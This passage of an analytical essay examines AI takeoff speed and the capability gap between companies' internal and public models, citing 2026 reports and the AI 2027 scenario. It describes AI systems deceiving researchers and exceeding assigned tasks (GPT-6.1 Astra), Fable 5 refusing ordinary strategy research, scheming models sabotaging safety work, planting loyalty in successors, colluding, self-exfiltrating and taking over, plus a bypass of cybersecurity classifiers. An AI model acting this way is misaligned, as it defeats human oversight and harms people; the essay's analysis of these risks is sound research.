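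Trammell thinks the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the AI workforce, an explosion can happen as the standard models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, it still happens, but later. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records. Trammell expects this to bring a large but one-time increase in how many can usefully work at once. Nobody has measured how fast the tools improve after that. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate work.

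In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes how an explosion might unfold if each round of improvement has a minimum length. AI progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, the rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as improvements run out. The dangerous part for a company's staff would be the acceleration and the fast exponential growth after it, and both could begin and end without growth ever becoming infinite.

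### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the condition is met if the product exceeds 1. The first is the returns to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, increases effective research effort. The third is how much the index rises as software becomes more efficient, which is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. With these values, progress can keep accelerating if one extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

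Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive, but a rough calculation suggests a smaller gain. Claude models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to 9% per point, whereas meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

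The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that change alone, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining.

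### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic's own figures show that AI now writes most of its code. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that it was over 90% by November. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Coding is therefore no longer much of a bottleneck, but these figures don't measure how much faster Anthropic develops better models, because code is only one input to research and more code is not always better.

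A more informative figure is the share of research and development that Claude leads, with people providing only high-level supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic based this estimate on its own models' ratings, so it would be too high if the models tend to overrate such work. The rise is evidence that automation is spreading from coding to choosing what to work on. But the other 74% may include the hardest decisions, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the research Claude leads.

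The number of AI agents is still far below the millions that Chan and colleagues imagine. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human researcher's workday. Existing systems are therefore a poor test of whether a million agents could work together usefully.

The evidence on the quality of AI research is mixed. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This matters for the shortage of chips because a company that chooses better experiments can run fewer of them. But choosing a single next step is a much smaller decision than choosing which line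 of research to pursue for a year, so the advantage might not carry over.

Cunningham and colleagues also find mixed results in the test reports that developers publish with new models. The models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, where the goal is a better score on a clear measure, but they usually fail on complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. AI may therefore be better at improving software that works than at finding out why a training run has gone wrong. But benchmark questions differ from the problems that arise in training real models, so these results can't show how much either ability changes the pace of research.

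One sign that AI progress has sped up is the faster growth of the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, counted in human working time. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take an expert several months. The data can't show whether AI systems doing research caused the acceleration, since a single human breakthrough followed by a burst of improvements could produce the same pattern. Two or three years of data are also too few to tell a temporary acceleration from a lasting one. Ord adds that the time horizon could rise without limit because a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked other abilities that people have.

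There is some evidence that AI has contributed to faster progress at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that the company's models are probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, partly because of internal AI systems.

How far software alone could take a company is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software accounts for somewhat less than half of the combined gain if its efficiency grows threefold a year, and more than half if it grows tenfold. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the improvement that computing power cannot explain, but estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. If researchers have overestimated that computing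 power, they have underestimated software progress, and correcting the error would raise estimates of r. Even if r is higher, a company might need few chips for its final training run but many for the experiments that lead up to it.

Better measurements would help, but Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way. The outcome depends on returns at levels of AI that nobody has built yet, and these may be higher or lower than today's. But the concern about a single company does not require an explosion. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the company would make a decade of progress every year.

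## How faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models

The deployment lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its public release. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. If a developer eventually releases every model it builds and no rival offers anything better, the gap equals the capability the developer gained during the lag.

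Suppose C(t) is the capability of the best internal model at time t, and the public gets models that capable after a lag L. The gap is then C(t) − C(t − L), which is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. Epoch AI's capabilities index scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 158. At that rate of about one point a month, a three-month lag leaves the public about three points behind. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lag would leave the public about 30 points behind, which is nearly the distance from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, even if the company became no more secretive.

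Some quantities, such as software efficiency, grow by multiplication, so it makes more sense to compare them as ratios. A three-month lag leaves outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4 if efficiency doubles every six months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. For a given lag, the ratio stays constant under steady exponential growth and rises only while the doubling time is shrinking, as it does in an intelligence explosion.

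### A projection for 2028 and 2029

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, applies this reasoning to safety researchers, auditors and others outside the leading companies. Its figures come from the AI Futures model, a forecasting model by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The figures estimate how many times faster software research would go with the best internal model, and with the models that insiders had three or six months earlier.

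| Date and milestone | Speed-up inside | Three months behind | Inside ÷ outside | Six months behind | Inside ÷ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, automated coding | 2.8 | about 2 | 1.4 | about 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029, AI better than top experts | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 190 |

In May 2029, outsiders get the speed-up of 84 that insiders had in February. The lag is three months throughout, but the insiders' speed-up grows from 1.4 times the outsiders' to about 9 times and then to about 20 times. By May, insiders could do in a day what would take more than four and a half years without AI, while outsiders could do 84 days' worth. To keep the ratio where it was in June 2028, the company would have to cut the lag to about ten days.

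These are projections, and some are little more than guesses. The post has question marks beside both outsider figures for June 2028, so the starting ratio of 1.4 is uncertain too. According to the post, the table probably also overstates the gap, because many outsiders would work on problems that AI speeds up less than software research. Most importantly, the steep rise depends on automated research continuing to accelerate. If research became ten times as fast and then grew at a steady exponential rate, the ratio would rise once and then stay constant.

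The lag could also change. It includes time for testing, building safeguards, getting approval and finding enough chips to serve customers. AI could shorten some of this work, and a company that needs revenue has good reason to hurry. The post still predicts that lags will grow, mainly because governments will have more say over releases. Some legal duties also apply specifically to public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) gives the example of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model. The gap stays constant only if the lag shrinks as fast as progress speeds up, which is hard when people have to do the reviews.

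### Other ways outsiders fall behind

A company may never release its best model. *Model access for third-parties* ranks this as the most serious cause of unequal access. Soon afterwards, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release Model 2, but staff used both models heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

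Model 2's lead depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the lead because Anthropic did not train Model 2 in a wide range of general skills. If so, public models could be close behind on a general index but much further behind in the skills that speed up AI research. Anthropic had trouble measuring the improvement because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

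Safeguards can create a gap even when there is no lag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the two models have identical weights, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for attempts to train other models on Claude's answers, and for work on frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the software for large training runs. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers these requests instead.

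The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected by the blocking. But the blocked requests included requests for some of the work that could drive an intelligence explosion. For an outside team trying to build a frontier model, Fable 5 was often no better than Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it blocked these requests because it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards.

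*Model access for third-parties* predicted that safeguards would not contribute much to the gap, but several commenters disagreed. A researcher at Forethought reported that Fable fairly often refused to help with strategy research, including reviewing documents. Someone from METR wrote that working under Fable's safeguards all the time would seriously impair METR's ability to measure how good AI is at AI research. Another user got refusals when working on unusual model designs, though one did about two million tokens of work on small experimental models without any trouble that day.

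Price has mattered less so far. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day of expert research takes about half a million output tokens, which would cost about $25. The input could cost more, because agents reread long files many times, but the total would probably still be less than a researcher's daily pay.

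Computing capacity may be a bigger obstacle. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension in June, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and from 8 July they had to buy credits, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The same chips can serve customers or run agents for the company's own researchers. As those agents become more useful, the company gives up more research for every token it sells, so it has a reason to raise prices or tighten limits.

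Employees can also fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular job). *Model access for third-parties* expects this to give them only a small advantage, because a model that is good at internal tasks should also be good at similar tasks elsewhere. One commenter pointed out that people who study AI systems have different needs from people who use them for work. Someone looking for a hidden fault may need to retrain the model or inspect its internal workings, which an ordinary customer account does not allow.

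### Reasons to release

Companies need revenue to pay for chips, and customers will pay more for better models. Another commenter on the same post doubted that companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. One reply was that a company could keep its largest model internal and use it to train smaller ones for sale. Customers would still get a better and cheaper product each year, but it would always be behind the internal model. The need for revenue therefore limits how long a company can go without releasing a better model, but it does not force the company to sell its best one.

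Competition gives companies reasons both to release models and to hold them back. If one company withholds a model, customers can go to a competitor, whose product also limits how far behind the public can fall. But Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies have a strong incentive to keep AI that speeds up research to themselves, because rivals could use it to catch up. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that helping rivals catch up may be the biggest drawback of public release, though it still advises against delays unless development slows too. A company can sell a model and reduce how much it helps rivals by blocking its use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

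Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also limit the gap. They solve the problem of tuning access, since users can retrain them freely and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average difference in capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Open developers may therefore need longer than four months to catch up.

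Epoch's estimate also compares open-weight models with closed models that are mostly already public, so open-weight models are further behind companies' internal models. If the public is three months behind a company's internal models, open-weight models are about seven months behind. In the AI Futures projection, even a six-month lag leaves outsiders 190 times slower by May 2029. Open-weight developers might fall further behind if companies stopped releasing their best models, because some of these developers train on the answers of public models. Open-weight models are therefore a useful check on the gap at today's speed, but would be a weak one in a fast takeoff.

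### The release record of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a long gap. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs of the model's abilities worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. Staff got the model on 24 February. The public learned of it on 26 March because Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026). By then some early-access customers were already trying it.

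Anthropic reported that staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work while only selected customers had access. The public got a model of this class 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released the slightly more capable Fable 5 on 9 June. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards, so at least part of the delay went into making a public version safer.

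Public access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the order restricted internal use as well.

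The government had imposed the controls after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same software flaws. It trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, just over 18 weeks after Mythos Preview's first internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* also mentions a government restriction on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

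The Mythos gap was large because Mythos Preview was a big advance and Anthropic then held it back. Accelerating research does not seem to have caused the gap. Anthropic found that the model had improved faster than the previous trend, but attributed this to factors other than AI speeding up its research. A similar gap could open in a slow takeoff, so a wide gap alone does not show that progress is accelerating.

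OpenAI, by contrast, delayed its next model, Astra, only briefly. Axios reported that in August the company was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and added two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month.

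*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version after GPT-6 Astra, on safety grounds. Gangwar reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Cancelling a release creates a lasting gap between internal and public models only if the company keeps using the cancelled model internally. If staff stop using it, the best internal model may be one the public already has.

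The public could still turn to a rival's models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and has since followed it with Fable 5.2.

### Whether the lag is growing

Companies rarely publish the date on which staff first used a model, so most lags have to be estimated from other dates.

| Model | Earliest useful date | General release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training ended in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
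| OpenAI o3 | Announced on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use began on 24 February 2026 | None, but the similar Fable 5 came out on 9 June | 3.5 months to a similar model |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Training data ran to June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Probably 2 to 3 months at most |
| Model 2 | In internal use by mid-July 2026 | None planned as of August | No end date |
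| GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal testing by September 2026 | Cancelled | No end date |

These intervals start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable. GPT-4's interval includes work done before the model was ready to use, whereas OpenAI staff probably had o3 before the company announced it. The figure for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and could be too low if Anthropic added recent data to a model that staff were already using. Even so, the table shows no sign that lags are getting longer for released models, and if anything they have become shorter since GPT-4.

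An average lag is misleading, however, because it leaves out models that never reach the public. Anthropic could release ten models a month after first using them and keep an eleventh internal for good, and the average lag would still be a month. The clearest change in 2026 was that companies and the US government held back or restricted several of the strongest models. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that such restrictions will go much further, and that companies will probably not release superhuman AI researchers widely before reaching superintelligence.

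Exceptions like these have not always lasted. On 1 September Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its most capable model. If that comparison included Model 2, the public got a more capable model less than three weeks after learning that Model 2 existed. However, Fable 5.1 still had safeguards that may not have applied to staff.

There is also no clear evidence yet that faster research is widening the gap. In June Anthropic had not observed AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1's contribution to research speed was in line with existing trends. If the pace doubles, a three-month lag will put public models as far behind internal ones as a six-month lag does now.

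## The argument that a fast takeoff puts the main risk inside one company

A gap between internal and public models is most dangerous if the internal model can do something decisive before outsiders catch up. Many people who expect a fast takeoff think this will happen. Their argument has four premises:

1. Once AI automates AI research, AI progress becomes much faster.
2. The company that builds the best system uses it internally before anyone else can.
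3. That system becomes capable enough to decide the outcome before rivals, governments or the public can respond.
4. Whoever directs the system then shapes what follows, or the system itself does if nobody really directs it.

If all four premises are true, the point of no return comes during internal deployment, even if the harm occurs years later and far away. Safeguards inside the company would then prevent the most harm. Based on existing data, sharp acceleration is about as likely as not, and staff already get the best models first, so the dispute is mostly about the last two premises.

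METR and Apollo Research both made this case in early 2025. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the practice of testing models just before release. A powerful AI can endanger the public before it has any customers, unlike a car, which mainly endangers the people who will ride in it. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Some of this could happen during training, so a test just before release would come too late. METR also pointed out that training a model is harder to undo than deploying it. A company can stop harmful use by cutting off access, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist.

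Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo, explained why safeguards might be weaker inside a company. An unsafe product can damage a company's reputation and drive away customers, but an unsafe internal tool carries less of this risk. Safeguards also tend to make a model less capable, so staff have a reason to want fewer of them. The main worry was scheming, in which a system pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned. A scheming system that did AI research could hide its abilities in tests, accumulate computing power or sabotage safety work. For a decade, outsiders had been able to extrapolate AI progress from public results. If most progress happened in private, those results would become a poor guide, and outsiders would find it harder to prepare. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was speculative, because companies disclosed little about their internal systems.

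### From Agent-4 to Agent-5

The best-known version of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors wrote in 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. OpenBrain designs its models to speed up AI research. It sells Agent-1, withholds Agent-2, and releases only a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public.

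Agent-3 can do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027. Its 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirty times, but research goes only four times as fast because coding is just one part of it. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies at work, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and reliably rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answers. But Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. As long as it seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5, and Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to it instead of to the company.

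OpenBrain nearly finds out in time. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, discovers that Agent-4 does some safety research better when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if the noise were interfering with deliberate sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, but neither finding is conclusive. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, but a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives takes charge and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

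| Date | Event | Use of the newest system |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-3 finds signs of sabotage by Agent-4 | Internal |
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Internal |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests | Internal |
| December 2027 | Humans probably have their last plausible chance to keep control | Internal, with a limited release to senior officials |
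| Mid-2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public | External |
| 2029 | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart design a joint successor that serves the AIs' goals | External |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons | External |

The harm therefore happens in external deployment, about two years after the public release and two and a half years after the point of no return. The point of no return is also partly external. In December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. They lose this ability because cabinet members and military leaders, many of whom already talk to Agent-5 for hours every day, come to rely on its advice. Strictly limiting who could use Agent-5 might have kept a shutdown possible for longer.

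The best time to intervene is earlier, in October, when the decision is still about internal use and nobody has built Agent-5. If two of the six had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using Agent-4. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, which branches off at this decision, OpenBrain slows down and shuts Agent-4 off, and humans stay in control.

A detailed story can make an unlikely chain of events seem probable. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had given the specific goals of its AI systems a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. But the general argument requires only that the system has some goal its developers did not intend and can pass it on, and that nobody stops it.

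### Why release may be too late to intervene

Lifland made a more general version of the argument in *Beware delaying public deployment*. In his scenario, a company uses model A internally to develop a more capable model, B, and then releases B. If B can take over and its goals favour doing so, it does. Otherwise the company uses B to develop the next model, and the cycle repeats. Although the takeover happens after a public release, Lifland thinks that concentrating on making releases safe would be too late, because the AI that did the research has already determined the goals of the AI that takes over.

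Refusing to release B would help in theory, because taking over from inside a company requires more capability than taking over after a release. But Lifland doubts that the company could keep B inside. B might be able to appear safe in every test, or outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it. Competition would make such a useful system hard to hold back. B could also escape, or a rival could steal it.

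Lifland concludes that once models can do nearly all AI research, companies should ideally release each one to the public before using it for their own research. Outsiders could then discover its faults while it does less critical work. Lifland also worries that making developers liable for harm could backfire, because liability would encourage companies to delay releases but would do little about internal use, which rarely harms anyone directly.

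The argument is strongest for faults that pass unnoticed from one model to the next. It is weaker if staff can find and remove a bad goal after training, since A would then have much less influence over what B does. It also doesn't cover outsiders who misuse public models, for example to make biological weapons. Lifland accepts that delaying the first models with a significant risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. Over several years the effect is less clear, because public access also helps defenders and lets society see what AI can do.

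### When a small group directs the system

A company's AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying the wrong people. *AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Taking over a country normally requires the help of thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI can do their jobs, the group no longer needs their help.

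The group that directs an internal system could be very small. Stix and colleagues consider a case in which only the chief executive, and not even the board, has access. They also note that an employee who can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each request, could tell the model to always serve that employee's interests. In a mild real example, the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok 3 for a time included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok was a public product, so outsiders could at least examine its answers, but they could not do this with a model that only a few executives could use.

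A fast takeoff makes this more dangerous because it could turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, the army, the courts and rival companies would probably have AI systems nearly as good as the plotters' own, but in a fast one they might still be using much weaker models from a few months earlier.

A coup could also end with the AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempted one would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. The two dangers still call for different safeguards, since employees can watch an AI for signs of sabotage, but oversight of the company's leaders has to come from someone outside the leadership.

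### How the forecast has changed

AI 2027 was never a confident prediction about 2027. When it was published, its authors' individual median forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, and they thought the scenario's 2027 events could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August forecasts were only slightly earlier.

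The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. This puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their model's most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance.

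All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

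The evidence behind this revision is uncertain. METR described the 80% figure as a guess. When it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. A speed-up of 1.7 is also far below Agent-4's fifty. The finding is good evidence that automation can accelerate progress, but not that one company will soon be able to decide everyone's future.

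Some people who expected a slower takeoff have become much more worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain.

### Rivals a few months behind

No company can dominate the others if they all have similar systems. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore describes a variant in which OpenBrain has two competitors only one month behind. The original scenario put competitors three to nine months behind, a gap that already looked too long at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead.

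A rival's lag, like the public's, matters more when progress is faster. When algorithmic progress runs at 1.7 times the old pace, a rival two months behind is missing what would once have taken about three and a half months. At Agent-4's speed, the same rival is missing more than eight years' worth.

Competition can also make the danger worse. The committee in *AI 2027* keeps using Agent-4 largely because DeepCent is two months behind. DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems make a deal at humanity's expense. Close rivals are therefore a good reason to doubt that the risk lies inside one company, but it could still lie in internal deployment at several companies at once.

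Rivals would help more if competition made every company release its models often. Each model would then be only slightly better than the last, and outsiders could find a fault before it had passed through many generations of models. This protection disappears if companies compete by keeping their best research models to themselves.

### Governments that notice

Governments might notice an intelligence explosion and step in. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells US officials about Agent-2 early in 2027, and by August the White House is planning for the possibility that an AI goes rogue. Britain's official AI testers learn nothing, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before "deployment", which it defined as external deployment only. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, and government representatives join the committee that supervises OpenBrain.

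They still fail to stop Agent-4 because the evidence against it is ambiguous, the whole project depends on it, and officials are afraid of losing to China. More information would help only with the first problem. This part of the story rests on a judgement about politics, and a government less worried about China might well act differently.

The US government can act quickly, as it did with the export controls on Claude Fable 5. But it was responding to a weakness that researchers at another company had found in a public model, and outsiders have fewer chances to warn of problems with an internal one. *Beware delaying public deployment* also points out that the controls may have delayed internal use but did not delay development.

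### Reach into the outside world

An AI that runs only on a company's servers cannot do much physical damage. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets its weapons and factories through external deployment, with the help of soldiers, investors and construction workers. By the end of 2028 the new factories produce a million robots a month. Many people could become suspicious and refuse to cooperate, so the outcome is settled in November 2027 only if almost none of them do.

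In the scenario, they have no apparent reason to refuse. The AI gives excellent advice, new medicines arrive every week, and earlier warnings seem to have been wrong. The authors think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is hard to accept, because ordinary lobbyists often lose and Agent-5 has to win almost every time. The story is more convincing if, as the authors expect, Agent-5 is far better at persuasion than any human.

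A system could also reach the outside world without being released. METR mentions that an internal agent could copy its weights to other computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. But an escaped copy would probably have far less computing power than the original had at the company, and the company could use its own AI systems to search for it.

If outside researchers could reliably detect a hidden goal after release, a fault that began inside the company could still be corrected in mid-2028.

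### Improvement without real users

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that a company could develop superintelligence in isolation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself using only internal tests might get better at the tests without getting much better at the work they are meant to represent. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems.

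In Reed's view, AI gets good at what it can practise. The internet contains vast amounts of code, so models can practise programming, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Being able to predict the text of a political biography perfectly would not give a model the skills to become president. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist.

Simulations would not solve the problem either. If the AI didn't yet understand a task, it couldn't check whether a simulation of that task was accurate. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows exactly what millions of customers will do with a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that superintelligence across most fields will require slow and expensive deployment throughout the economy, and that the growing policy focus on internal deployment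 may be misplaced.

One reply is that an AI does not need to know everything before it leaves the company, as long as it can learn very quickly afterwards. Reed answers that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. This is a good reason to doubt that they would find a perfect method, but a very good one might be enough.

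A company could also pay for the missing experience. OpenBrain spends billions of dollars on people who record themselves doing long tasks. Reed accepts that a company could build its own factories to collect data, but thinks this would still tie progress to the pace of the real economy. A cheaper option is to sell an older model and learn from how customers use it. Progress would then depend on external deployment, but the company could still keep its most capable system internal.

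Reed makes an exception for coding, where a company such as Anthropic can learn from its own use of its models. This exception matters because an AI needs to be good at AI research, not at running a hospital, to plant a hidden goal in its successor, and a company can let it practise AI research every day. Reed's argument therefore casts more doubt on whether an isolated system could take over the world within months than on whether it could corrupt its successors.

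METR's November findings don't settle the matter, because most of the tests in the index it used have clear goals and checkable answers, and Reed would also expect rapid progress on such tasks. A more informative question is whether Anthropic's models are improving just as fast at jobs for which the company has little data, such as negotiating a contract or managing a building site.

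## The argument that a slow takeoff puts the main risk in economy-wide adoption

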